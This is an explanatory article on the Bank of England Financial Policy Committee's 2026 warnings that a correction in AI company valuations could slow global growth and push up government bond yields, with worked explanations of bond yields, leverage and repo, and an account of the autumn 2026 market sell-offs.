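# How an AI valuation crash could spread to global growth and government bond yields, according to the Bank of England

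## The Committee, the AI boom and how government bond yields work

The Financial Policy Committee of the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, looks for risks to the financial system as a whole and acts to reduce them. In the record of its 25 September 2026 meeting, published on 30 September, the committee warned that a correction in the value of AI companies (a sharp, broad fall in prices from levels that look too high) could slow global growth and raise governments' borrowing costs.

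### The Financial Policy Committee

After the British government had to rescue some banks in the 2008 crisis, policymakers concluded that supervising banks one at a time had left a gap. Parliament created the Committee to fill it. The Bank dates the Committee's creation to 2011, and the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) notes that the Act behind its present form came into force on 1 April 2013. The Committee's first duty is to find and reduce systemic risks, which threaten the resilience of the whole financial system. Subject to that, it supports the government's economic policy. The Bank's separate Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates.

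The Committee normally has thirteen members, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee*. Six are Bank officials: the Governor (Andrew Bailey in 2026), four deputy governors and the executive director for financial stability strategy and risk. The other seven are the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, five outsiders with experience in financial services, and a Treasury official who has no vote. The outsiders in 2026 included Randall Kroszner, a former governor of the US Federal Reserve.

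The Committee can give binding directions to the Financial Conduct Authority and to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank that supervises individual banks and insurers. The Bank of England's *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* lists the subjects these directions can cover: capital requirements for lending to particular sectors, limits on a bank's total borrowing relative to its capital, and limits on mortgage lending. The Committee can also make recommendations to the two regulators, which must either follow them or publicly explain why they have not.

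The Committee's best-known tool is the countercyclical capital buffer. Capital here means money from a bank's shareholders, which absorbs losses before anyone who has lent to the bank loses money. At the buffer's current rate of 2%, a bank holds an extra £2 of capital for every £100 of its UK lending, after weighting each loan by its risk. In a downturn, the Committee can cut the rate so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. Financial News reported in *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) that the Committee left the rate at 2% in September.

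None of this affects the price of American technology shares or stops a fund in New York from selling British bonds. The Committee can only make the British financial system better able to withstand a correction that starts abroad, and warn people that one may come.

The Committee reports its views in two publications, the record of its meetings and the Financial Stability Report. The record follows each of its four yearly meetings and gives headline judgements, then numbered paragraphs on what members discussed and decided. The Financial Stability Report, which by law appears twice a year, goes to Parliament and is far longer. The July 2026 edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) ran to more than 120 pages, with charts, data and a modelled scenario of an AI correction. The Chancellor and the Governor met on 26 February 2026 to discuss the previous edition, according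 to the government's *Meeting minutes* (2026).

In summer and late autumn, the record covers the same ground as the report and refers to it for detail. The Bank published the September record without an accompanying report, so readers who want the analysis behind its sentences on AI need the July report or the one published on 26 November.

### AI-related shares in autumn 2026

There is no official list of AI companies, so estimates of the boom's size depend on which companies are counted. The Bank of England's short staff analysis *All chips in!* (October 2025) defines "AI stocks" as 30 members of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, that JP Morgan identified as heavily affected by AI. They include property companies and power utilities as well as chipmakers, because data centres need buildings and electricity. For its July 2026 report, the Bank used a different set of stocks,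 drawn from the holdings of AI-focused investment funds.

Journalists more often write about the "magnificent seven": Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Tesla and Nvidia. The Irish Times' *Stock market 'concentration risk' now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025) uses this list in reporting the International Monetary Fund's worries about the weight of a few companies in the index. The list only partly overlaps with the hyperscalers, the few large companies that build and run most of the data centres used for AI. The Bank counts five hyperscalers: Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. *Nvidia, Apple And Microsoft Now Represent Over 21% Of The S&P 500* (Prior, 2026) counts only three companies.

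| Companies counted | Share of the S&P 500's value | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan's 30 AI stocks | about 26% | late 2022 | Bank of England |
| JP Morgan's 30 AI stocks | about 44% | October 2025 | Bank of England |
| Information technology sector | 35% | October 2025 | The Irish Times |
| Basket from AI funds' holdings | about a quarter | end of 2022 | Bank of England |
| Basket from AI funds' holdings | about half | 25 June 2026 | Bank of England |
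| Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft | over 21% | October 2026 | Prior |

The two figures for the same month, 35% and 44%, differ mostly because index compilers classify Alphabet, Amazon and Meta outside the technology sector. The Bank's two baskets had nearly the same share of the index in 2022, so it is reasonable to say that the AI share roughly doubled in three and a half years. The growth is probably a little overstated, because the Bank's July calculation used the companies that were in the index in June 2026 for every date, which favours companies that did well.

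The S&P 500 in turn makes up about half the value of all the world's listed shares, so on the Bank's June figures its AI-related members accounted for about a quarter of global share value. Asian companies such as Samsung add to that share. London's indices hold far fewer AI companies, and a correction would reach Britain mainly through world markets. The American share could grow further. In July the Bank expected the AI model developers OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic did so in November.

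The world's listed shares were already worth more than $100 trillion before 2026, so a quarter of them comes to roughly $25 trillion or more. People use "multi-trillion-dollar" for two different quantities. One is market value, the price of a share multiplied by the number of shares, which can fall by trillions in a week without anyone having spent anything. The other is planned spending on data centres, chips and power. In October 2025 Bank of England staff cited a McKinsey estimate that data centres for AI would need $5.2 trillion of investment by 2030, and a Morgan Stanley estimate of $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028. A correction is a fall in market value. It hurts growth partly by reducing planned spending, some of which companies now finance with debt. The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth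 Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

The simplest measure of whether the shares are too expensive is the forward price-to-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next 12 months. In early October 2025 the median AI stock in JP Morgan's basket traded at 31 times expected earnings, against 19 for the broader S&P 500. A high ratio does not prove there is a bubble, because profits may grow quickly. If a company's profits double in four years, a price of 31 times next year's profit is only about 15 times the profit it will be making by then. Bank of Italy economists, whose work the staff analysis cites, found that AI valuations are justifiable if the forecast growth occurs.

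The cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, or CAPE, divides the share price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, rather than by forecast earnings. Averaging smooths out booms and slumps. In October 2025 the CAPE of the S&P 500 was close to its peak in the dot-com bubble, the run-up in internet shares that ended in 2000. The Committee prefers a variant, the excess CAPE yield, which inverts the ratio and subtracts the inflation-adjusted yield on government bonds. For example, if the CAPE is 40, investors get $2.50 of average earnings for every $100 of shares, or 2.5%. If government bonds yield 1.5% after inflation, shareholders get one percentage point extra for bearing the risk. If bond yields then rise by half a percentage point and share prices don't change, that extra return falls by half.

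The Bank of England reported that by 25 June 2026 the excess yield on the S&P 500 was edging down towards levels last seen in the dot-com years. Excluding the top 30 AI stocks, it was still around its lowest since 2007. This means the rest of the market looked expensive too, and would have little protection if AI shares fell.

The US Federal Reserve's stability report of November 2026 found that the forward ratio had fallen over the previous year because analysts raised their profit forecasts, according to *美联储重磅报告*, a summary by 樊 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The ratio remained above its historical median, and the extra return on shares over safe bonds was still near the bottom of its historical range. So the measure based on profit forecasts had improved, while those that compare shares with bonds or past profits still looked stretched. Much of the argument about AI valuations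 depends on whether the forecasts are right.

*Magnificent Seven Hit All Time High* (McIntyre, 2026) reported that the magnificent seven as a group stood at a record three days before the Committee met. By 18 November, *Apple Is the Only Magnificent Seven Stock Near a Record* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that only Apple was still near its own record. But the Bank found in its November report that valuations were still high on some measures, according to the Hong Kong newspaper article *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (信報財經新聞, 2026).

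### Bond prices and yields

A government borrows by selling bonds. An ordinary UK government bond, or gilt, pays its holder a fixed sum each year and returns its face value on a set date. Until then, investors can trade it, and its price changes. The yield is the annual return a buyer earns on the price paid. Because the bond's payments are fixed, a lower price means a higher yield.

A ten-year gilt that pays £4 a year on a face value of £100 costs £100 when such bonds yield 4%. If the market yield rises to 5%, new bonds pay £5 a year, and nobody will give £100 for the old one. Its price falls to about £92. A buyer at that price collects £4 a year and gains a further £8 when the government repays the full £100, which together give a return of 5% a year.

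Investors summarise this sensitivity in a number called duration. The bond in the example has a duration of about 8, and the rule is:

percentage change in price ≈ −duration × change in yield, in percentage points

If a bond has a duration of 8, a rise of one percentage point in its yield cuts its price by about 8%. This approximation slightly overstates large losses (the exact price here is £92.28). Duration is higher when investors must wait longer for their money, so a thirty-year gilt paying the same £4 would lose about 15% from the same rise in yield.

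A bondholder takes this loss at once, but the government's interest costs rise gradually. It keeps paying £4 on bonds it has already sold, and pays the new rate only when it borrows more or replaces a bond that has come due. Britain's debt has one of the longest average maturities among rich countries, which slows the process. Higher yields cost taxpayers money sooner when the debt is shorter, and the Bank of England observed in July 2026 that Britain, like other governments, had begun to issue shorter bonds.

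Why yields move is a separate matter from what they do to prices. Economists split a yield into parts:

yield ≈ average expected policy rate + term premium + default premium

The policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets. An investor with money to lend for ten years could instead make a series of loans lasting a few months each and earn roughly the average policy rate over the decade, so a ten-year bond has to offer a competitive yield. The term premium is the extra yield that investors want for holding the long bond, because its price may swing and inflation may erode the value of its fixed payments. The default premium compensates them for the chance that the government fails to pay in full.

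Analysts usually put the default premium close to zero for countries that borrow in their own currency, such as Britain and the United States. In these countries, doubts about the public finances mainly raise the term premium, because investors fear inflation or a glut of new bonds. The default premium can be large for euro area members because they cannot create euros at will. Economists cannot observe any of these parts of the yield directly, so they estimate them from models and surveys, and the estimates often differ.

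The split matters because the parts can move in opposite directions. When an economy weakens, investors expect the central bank to cut its policy rate, and the first part falls. But a weaker economy also brings in less tax. According to the Bank of England's record of the Committee's June discussion, if investors lost faith in AI's contribution to growth, some governments would have to borrow more, and buyers might demand higher yields and term premia for the added fiscal risk. Yields have recently climbed to near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, for more than one reason. In the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Committee attributed the rise in British yields mainly to higher expected policy rates, and gave fiscal and political uncertainty a larger role in France.

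### Leverage, repo and deleveraging

Leverage is the use of borrowed money to hold a larger position than one's own funds allow. Suppose a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy and professional investors, buys £100 of the gilt in the example with £10 of its own money and £90 of borrowed money. If yields rise by one percentage point, the fund loses about £8, or 80% of its own money, while an investor who hadn't borrowed would lose 8%.

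Funds that buy government bonds this way mostly borrow through repurchase agreements, or repo. The fund sells the bond to a lender today and agrees to buy it back shortly afterwards, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The difference is the interest on the loan. The lender is fairly safe because it holds the bond and usually lends slightly less than the bond is worth. If the bond's price falls, the lender asks the fund for more cash or bonds. It can also refuse to renew the loan when it ends.

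A fund that cannot meet such a demand has to sell assets to repay its borrowing, which is called deleveraging. Funds may also deleverage by choice, to cut their risk before a lender forces them to. One fund's sales have little effect, but when many funds hold the same bonds with borrowed money, their sales push the price down further, which raises yields and leads lenders to make new demands. A fund may also sell whatever it can sell quickly, and government bonds are usually easier to sell than anything else it owns, so a loss on technology shares can lead funds to sell gilts.

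In the share market, some of this selling is automatic. Certain exchange-traded funds, which anyone can buy like a share, offer twice the daily movement of an index or a stock. A fund with $100 of investors' money holds $200 of shares. If the shares drop 10%, the fund loses $20, leaving $80 of investors' money and $180 of shares. To return to holding twice its investors' money in shares, it must sell $20 of them that same day, while prices are falling. In June 2026, American funds of this type held around $200 billion. That was small compared with the roughly $15 trillion in ordinary exchange-traded share funds, but the amount in AI-related stocks was growing fast.

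### Shocks, vulnerabilities and spillovers

The Committee's warnings rely on a distinction between shocks and vulnerabilities. A shock is an event that starts financial trouble, such as a war or a sudden loss of faith in a company's profits. A vulnerability is an existing weakness, such as high leverage, that makes a shock do more damage. A spillover occurs when stress spreads from one market to another.

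French government bonds were an example of all three in 2026. The shock came when fiscal and political uncertainty pushed up French yields. Hedge funds had borrowed to hold government bonds, and their deleveraging added to the rise, according to market intelligence that the Bank of England cited in November. Spillovers to other markets, including gilts, were limited. The same shock could have spread further if funds had been more leveraged, or if more of them had held both French bonds and gilts.

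AI can contribute at any of these points. It has created a vulnerability by concentrating share indices in a few companies. Bad news about AI can also set off older vulnerabilities, such as leverage, and AI raises the chance that a shock from abroad reaches Britain. A small shock of this kind came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that called into question how much computing power AI would need, and shares fell in many companies further down the AI supply chain. Bank of England staff argued that October that a fall in AI valuations would not necessarily do severe harm to the financial system while exposure to AI was mainly through shares, but that the danger would grow as companies borrowed to build AI infrastructure.

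## What the Bank of England's Committee warned in September 2026

When the Committee met in September 2026, government bond yields in several advanced economies were at levels not seen since 2008. According to Financial News, the main judgement in the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) was that linked vulnerabilities had become more likely to crystallise since the Committee's June meeting. This means that weaknesses the Committee already knew about were more likely to turn into losses, and that trouble in one could cause trouble in another.

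### The September record

The Committee was calmer about bond markets than this judgement suggests. It found that the financial system had been resilient to higher yields and that "market adjustments have been mostly gradual", according to Financial News. Gradual price falls give leveraged funds time to raise cash for their lenders. The Committee was less comfortable about gilts, where hedge funds' borrowing was stable but high and a sharp adjustment was still possible.

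Anadolu Ajansı, the Turkish state news agency, reports the Committee's reasons for its warning in *İngiltere Merkez Bankası, ülke ekonomisi için risk görünümünün kötüleştiği uyarısında bulundu* (2026). The first was the war with Iran, which had pushed energy prices up again and made growth and interest rates harder to predict. Another was that companies were issuing AI-related debt so quickly that capital markets had become more exposed to the industry's fortunes. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Not everybody always wins’* that worldwide issuance of this debt had reached about $450 billion for the year by early September.

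Other journalists connected this debt to share prices. Oral's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası'ndan AI ve borç uyarısı* (2026) described heavy borrowing combined with high valuations as a new area of risk for the financial system. The News International's *AI boom could trigger severe market shocks, Bank of England warns* (2026) paraphrased the Committee more loosely, as fearing that a sudden change in investors' mood could amplify losses in shares and credit worldwide.

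The Committee wants to loosen the leverage ratio, which limits a bank's total assets relative to its capital. The change could give British banks with large trading businesses about 5% more room to lend and trade. Financial News reported that the Committee judged that hedge funds might use some of that room to borrow more against shares. This would make sharp falls in share prices more likely, as well as losses at prime brokers, the bank divisions that lend to hedge funds. The Bank expects to consult on the reform in early 2027.

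The Committee also discussed private credit, climate risk and AI-related cyber attacks. But none of these press accounts quotes it on how a fall in AI shares would affect growth or government bonds. The Committee had explained those effects in writing in July.

### The chain from AI earnings to bond yields

The Bank of England makes this argument in one paragraph of its record of the June meeting, published on 7 July, and draws on a few sentences elsewhere in the document.

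1. Investors lower their forecasts of what AI companies will earn. The Committee states this. It says that the current forecasts depend on the successful building of infrastructure, on continued access to finance and on how fast the economy adopts AI.

2. AI share prices fall, and conditions in the market make the fall steeper. The Committee states this too. A few AI companies make up a large part of the main indices, many investors have bought shares because they were rising and may sell once they drop, and leverage has grown.

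3. Investors lower their forecasts of economic growth. This is also in the July text: a worse view of AI earnings "could, by extension, weaken growth expectations".

4. Growth itself slows. Here the reader must supply the link, because the paragraph moves straight from expected growth to government borrowing. The Committee does observe that AI investment is supporting growth in regions tied to the AI supply chain, so an end to that investment would presumably slow them. Its discussion of AI contains no estimate of the effect, and does not mention households spending less as their shares lose value.

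5. Governments borrow more. The Committee states this only for places where "growth outlooks were particularly reliant on AI developments". It does not name them. The reader must also supply the mechanism, which is presumably that a weaker economy yields less tax.

6. Buyers of government bonds demand higher yields, including higher term premia. The Committee states this as a possibility, since investors would want compensation for uncertainty and fiscal risk. The reader must assume that this effect outweighs the opposite pull of central banks' rate cuts, which the paragraph does not mention.

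7. The stress spreads to Britain and makes borrowing more expensive there. The Committee states this, again as a possibility.

8. Other vulnerabilities crystallise at the same time, such as hedge funds' leverage in government bonds or weak loans in private credit. The Committee judged in both July and September that this had become more likely. The reader must supply the idea that AI would be the common cause, since the Committee's reasons for the higher likelihood also include the energy shock.

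The July paragraph says nearly all the effects it describes "could" happen, but that lower growth expectations "would directly increase" government borrowing. Taken literally, this is too strong. A government's deficit depends on how much it collects in tax and how much it spends, and a change in investors' expectations affects neither until the economy slows. The claim makes better sense if it is about forecasts. If official forecasters also expect lower growth, they will predict more borrowing straight away, and bond buyers will respond to that prediction.

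The Committee also observed that markets currently expect AI-driven growth to help governments carry their debts. Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Leaving aside new borrowing for anything except interest, a government's debt as a share of national income changes each year by roughly

debt ratio × (interest rate − growth rate)

where both rates include inflation. If the debt equals 100% of national income and both rates are 4%, the ratio stays where it is. If growth then drops to 3%, the ratio rises by about one percentage point a year, with no change in taxes or spending policy. Investors who had counted on AI to keep growth at 4% would have reason to look again at a bond they had thought safe. The same formula implies that a correction would do little to public debt if it left long-run growth alone.

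A fall in AI shares could also raise government bond yields without slowing growth. In July the Committee pointed to a significant rise in hedge funds' leverage in share markets, and noted that the funds' holdings connect these markets to others, including government debt. If losses on shares forced these funds to sell government bonds, yields would rise within days, whereas slower growth would take months to reduce tax receipts noticeably. So a rise in yields just after a fall in shares would not by itself confirm the argument about growth and public borrowing.

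The Committee asked financial firms to check that their stress tests, and their assumptions about how asset prices move together, were keeping up with the risks. Many investors hold government bonds partly because bonds have often gained value when shares fell. If an AI correction raised yields, bonds would lose value along with shares instead of offsetting the losses.

In July the Committee judged that AI could raise productivity and long-term growth, and found little evidence so far that AI companies' borrowing was making it harder for other businesses or governments to raise money. It also considered AI companies' debt at the start of 2026 "relatively modest", which had helped to contain the immediate risk. But it worried about how fast the borrowing was growing, and about investors relying on forecasts that nobody can yet check.

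### How the warning changed from October 2025 to November 2026

In October 2025 the Committee's main concern about AI was share prices. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025) says that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that share valuations looked stretched on several measures. The Committee already thought AI-focused technology companies would be especially vulnerable if "expectations around the impact of AI become less optimistic", according to Bloomberg Government's *BOE Says Soaring AI Valuations Risk Sharp Market Correction* (2025), which also reported concern about challenges to the independence of the US Federal Reserve.

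The comparison with the dot-com peak also comes from this record, as does the idea that a sharp correction could interact with other vulnerabilities. City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on ‘high risk’ AI bubble* reports both. But in its headline judgements, the Committee listed pressure on government bond markets separately, alongside geopolitical tension and trade fragmentation. It expected global shocks to affect Britain because the country is an open economy and a financial centre.

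The Committee's language was a little stronger by December. Many valuations were now "materially stretched", particularly those of technology companies, and the Committee judged in the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025) that risks to financial stability had increased during the year. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025) also reported concern about risky lending and investors' use of borrowed money to bet on government bonds. Both concerns recur in every later version of the warning. The Bank was reassured that British banks had plenty of capital and that British households and companies had low overall debts.

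War in the Middle East then changed the order of events the Committee had in mind, so that a weaker economy would come first and set off a fall in overvalued assets. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) describes a large shock to energy supplies that would weigh on growth, raise inflation and tighten financial conditions. The damage to the world economy made it more likely that several vulnerabilities would crystallise at the same time. FIN.'s *BoE publishes FPC record* (2026) lists the stretched valuations of AI-focused American technology companies among that record's findings. In July the Committee also described the reverse, in which a fall in AI assets weakens the economy.

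The Committee made its largest additions in July. Besides the chain from AI earnings to bond yields, it reported a substantial increase in share-market leverage since December, and a rapid acceleration in AI companies' borrowing through public bonds, private credit and more complicated structures. It said this debt rests on assumptions about how much computing power customers will want, whether data centres can get electricity in time, and how fast buildings and chips lose their value. If these assumptions turned out wrong, both lenders and shareholders could lose money.

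The July record also noted that a memorandum between the United States and Iran had brought energy prices most of the way back down, and that bond yields had fallen with them. By September energy prices had risen again, yields had passed their earlier levels in a number of countries, and AI-related borrowing for the year was already more than double the total for 2025. Anadolu Ajansı reported the Committee's view that the outlook had worsened since July. The Committee had already made most of the argument before September, so the new warning differed mainly because conditions had deteriorated.

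In November the Committee added an explanation, absent from its September record, of how trouble might spread. The Bank of England wrote in that month's stability report that the financing of AI had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and was tying more of the financial system together. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the investor's chips. Each company's accounts then look healthier than they would if the money had come from outside, and each would suffer if the other got into trouble.

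According to the same report, investors' expectations of AI earnings had swung repeatedly since July. Vulnerabilities that the Committee had previously identified had amplified some of the market moves, but spillovers from one market to another had been limited. This is somewhat reassuring, though these swings tested markets much less than a lasting fall would.

The Committee also suggested in November that AI investment may be holding up interest rates around the world by adding to the demand for capital. If so, the end of the boom would remove one source of upward pressure on government bond yields, an effect that the July chain does not include.

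### Why the warning has no probability, date or size

Press accounts of the September warning report that crystallisation had become more likely, but not how likely it was. A rise from 2% to 4% would fit that description, and so would a rise from 30% to 35%, but the two would call for very different precautions. The earlier warnings have the same limitation, and combining them would not help because they did not all concern the same risk. In October 2025 the Committee warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased, and in December that risks to financial stability in general had increased. From its March 2026 meeting onwards, it repeatedly judged that several vulnerabilities had become more likely to crystallise at once.

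The Committee also did not say when a crash might happen. AI-related shares kept rising after its October 2025 warning, and the magnificent seven were at a record high just before the September 2026 meeting, so anyone who sold because they expected a crash within months would have sold too early. This does not show that the Committee was wrong, because a risk can increase without a crash following within a year, or at all. For the same reason, such a warning is very hard to prove wrong.

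The warning also does not specify how large the fall would be. "Sharp" could describe a drop of 15% or 50%, which would have very different effects on growth and lenders. The Bank did model an AI correction in its July report, but a scenario of this kind estimates the effects of an assumed shock, not its likelihood.

The Bank released its regular survey of systemic risks on the same day it published the record. More respondents than ever named AI as a key risk, according to bangkokbiznews' *BOE เตือนความเสี่ยงตลาดเงิน เมื่อเอไอปรับฐานรอบใหม่ ‘ไม่ใช่ทุกคนจะเป็นผู้ชนะ’* (2026). But a respondent could name AI while thinking a crash unlikely, or because they were worried about cyber attacks.

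The Committee works without a forecast because its stated aim is a financial system that can absorb a wide range of shocks instead of amplifying them. For this, the Committee needs to know which losses would spread and whether banks could bear them, and it can learn a good deal about both without knowing when shares will fall. The warning does not give the probability or size of a fall, which an investor would need to decide whether to hold AI shares and a finance minister would need to plan next year's borrowing.

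### Andrew Bailey's remarks

Bailey chairs the Committee as Governor, and newspapers often print his comments and its judgements under the same headline. However, his interviews and lectures give his own views, and the other members have not agreed the wording as they do for the Committee's record.

His concerns about AI go beyond share prices. ActionForex's *AI Risk Is Bigger Than Valuations* (31 August 2026) described his warning that frontier AI (the most capable models) could add to cyber risk, leverage and financial fragility. In an essay published on the same day as the September record, he argued that society should keep the ability to intervene in frontier AI systems, starting with rigorous tests of new models.

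He discussed valuations in a BBC interview the next day, 1 October. Asked whether an AI bubble could burst, he replied, "You could see some correction of asset prices at some point." He said the Bank was watching the money flowing into AI "very carefully" and expected "some shocks" to markets. He also said that AI had "great potential to strengthen growth", and according to Dina, he did not suggest that investors were wrong about the technology. He objected that everybody was "currently priced to be a winner", although in the past not everybody had won. He gave the example of Netscape, which he called the first market leader in internet search. Netscape was in fact known for its web browser, but it did lose an early lead and disappear.

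This is a different argument from the Committee's. Suppose five companies are competing for a market that will be worth $1 trillion to the winner, and investors value each company at $400 billion. Together the five are valued at $2 trillion, twice what the market will be worth. When one company wins, its value rises to $1 trillion and the other four become worthless, so shareholders as a group lose $1 trillion even though the technology works as well as people expected.

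A correction of this sort would hurt shareholders and lenders to the losing companies. But it would give investors little reason to lower their forecasts of growth or tax revenue, so the Committee's route to higher government borrowing would largely disappear. The hedge fund route would remain, because a fund with losses on borrowed money has to sell regardless of what caused them. Bailey did not draw this distinction in the interview, but it means that "some correction of asset prices", as he put it, could happen without the rest of the chain of events the Committee described.

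On 9 November, in a lecture at the University of Zurich, Bailey came closer to the Committee's argument. Investors might be pricing in gains that arrive late or never, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity*. A delay can do damage even if the profits eventually come, because a company that has borrowed to build a data centre must pay interest in the meantime. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* reports that he also named a loss of public trust in AI as a possible trigger. Public trust is not on the July list of what AI earnings depend on, but losing it could slow AI adoption, which is on the list.

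Bailey also told the Zurich audience that AI investment was one reason the British economy had held up better than expected, particularly in business services. He gave no estimate of the effect. If he is right, a sudden end to AI investment could slow the British economy directly, as well as through world markets.

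## The views that the Committee overstates or understates the danger

Most of the economists and investors who see the danger differently were explaining a bad day in the markets or advising clients, and few were responding to the Committee. Readers therefore have to compare their reasons with each step of the Committee's argument.

Other official bodies mostly agree with the Committee. By December 2025 the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had also warned of price corrections, according to BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 governments, told finance ministers in an August 2026 letter that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly correction. Its reasons included rising leverage in share markets and AI companies' investments in one another, according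 to A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026). The letter is hardly an independent opinion, because Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, signed it as the Board's chair. The European Central Bank (ECB) is more independent of the Bank of England, and its November 2026 review includes points that support each of the rival views.

### The case that the damage would be limited

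AI companies' profits are real and growing. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, about double that of a year earlier. The ECB accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept pace with expectations (Croucher, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, 2026). Dan Ives, a technology analyst long optimistic about AI shares, called November's selling "panic driven" and told investors that joining in was the wrong move.

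Deutsche Bank shares this optimism. It expects the companies in the S&P 500 to earn $430 per index share in 2027, 19% more than in 2026, according to EconoTimes. With the index at about 7,290 in early December, investors were paying 17 times those earnings, which is not excessive if profits grow that fast. If profits stay at their 2026 level, the index costs 20 times earnings. The bank's credit team was more cautious. It advised clients to hold less than the usual share of debt from chipmakers, new cloud-computing companies and data centres.

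The largest companies also pay for much of their capital spending themselves. In December 2025, Bailey told the BBC that AI companies differed from the dot-com firms because they had positive cash flows and were "not created on hope". Amanda Lynam, a credit strategist at Goldman Sachs, calculated in early November 2026 that the five hyperscalers' bond sales for the year equalled about 36% of their capital spending, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The rest came mainly from the cash their businesses generate.

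That cushion has become thinner since Bailey spoke. The ECB found that free cash flow, the cash a company has left from its operations after paying for buildings and equipment, turned negative for most American hyperscalers in 2026. Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Treasury Partners, thinks a slowdown in building would help, because it would free up cash and make the boom last longer. A company that takes in $100 billion from its operations and spends $110 billion on data centres has to borrow $10 billion. If it cuts that spending to $70 billion, it has $30 billion left over, whereas a dot-com start-up without profits could not have freed up cash this way.

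Shareholders take the first losses. Someone whose shares halve is poorer, but the company owes them nothing and does not default. Between 2000 and 2002 the S&P 500 lost about half its value, and the United States had a mild recession but no banking crisis. In 2008 the losses fell on banks that had borrowed heavily, and the result was far worse. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) judges that euro area banks have no material direct exposure to a correction in AI assets, although they could still lose money through their links with funds and other non-bank firms.

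Government bonds may also limit the damage. If investors bought them for safety in an AI correction, as they often do when shares fall, governments would pay less to borrow just as their tax receipts weakened.

Some go further and argue that a correction would do good. Croucher, an editor at Newsweek, expects more selective investment to direct capital towards uses of AI that pay for themselves. He compares AI with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, which ended in many bankruptcies but left behind networks that people eventually used. But he writes that the damage will be much deeper if the trouble spreads from share prices to credit.

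Ives and Saperstein both work in a business that does better when clients stay invested. They could still be right, but the ECB's observation about earnings supports their case better than their own confidence does.

### The case that official warnings are too mild

The $40 billion that the imaginary hyperscaler saves under Saperstein's remedy is money that chipmakers, builders and power companies had expected to earn. A hyperscaler can protect its lenders by cutting its spending, but if all five do so at once, the economy slows. People who think the warnings are too mild can therefore accept nearly everything the optimists say about the strength of these companies and still expect a recession.

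They can also point to the ECB's view that optimism about AI is "partly offsetting" the harm from the energy shock that followed the war with Iran, by supporting both markets and growth. If this is right, a correction would remove one source of growth from an economy already under strain.

The Committee's July account left out households. Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and formerly the IMF's second-in-command, focused on them in an essay in The Economist in October 2025. Americans had moved much more of their wealth into shares than before earlier crashes. She estimated that a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion, about 70% of annual US output, and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. People who feel poorer spend less, even if AI companies keep building data centres. Her figures assume a very large fall and don't measure how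 likely one is.

Governments would have less room to help in a crash. The Bank of England wrote in its November report that rising public debt was reducing governments' capacity to respond to future shocks. US federal debt held by the public was about a third of national income when the dot-com recession began in 2001, and is now about equal to it. Central banks can still cut interest rates, but inflation makes that harder. In late November 2026, with shares falling, traders were nearly certain that the Federal Reserve would raise rates in December.

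Jamie Dimon, the head of JP Morgan, told the BBC in October 2025 that he was "far more worried than others" about a serious market correction. His remark was more about the likelihood of a fall than the harm it would do. Bénédicte Lowe, a strategist at the French bank BNP Paribas, addressed the harm a year later, saying that "no market can weather a proper unwind of the tech trade". Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) quotes her on one of the market's worst days of the autumn, when people tend to make less measured forecasts.

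Much of the pessimists' evidence comes from the same central banks whose warnings they find too weak. The two sides disagree mainly about how to combine that evidence. The Committee lists weaknesses that could make one another worse, while Gopinath starts with a crash of a given size and calculates what it would cost.

### The sell-offs of autumn 2026

American shares reached a record on 6 October, but AI shares began slipping in the middle of the month, and the first big fall came just after the midterm elections of 3 November. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Democratic Party won both houses of Congress and many governorships, and that voters backed local limits on data centres. Investors feared that companies would have to delay their data centres. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about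 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028.

On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest companies on the technology-heavy Nasdaq exchange, lost $2.5 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Chip shares fell 12% as a group. Amazon and Alphabet each fell only 2.2%, so investors were distinguishing companies that could pay for their own data centres from those that depended on the boom.

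According to the Chinese portal Sina, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a London conference on 10 November that the selling seemed orderly and was not a pressing problem. She also said that a repricing of AI companies' shares and debt was not necessarily something to worry about. The S&P 500 rose that week, as CNA's *Stocks fall but Wall Street notches a winning week* (2026) records, but the larger fall came the following week.

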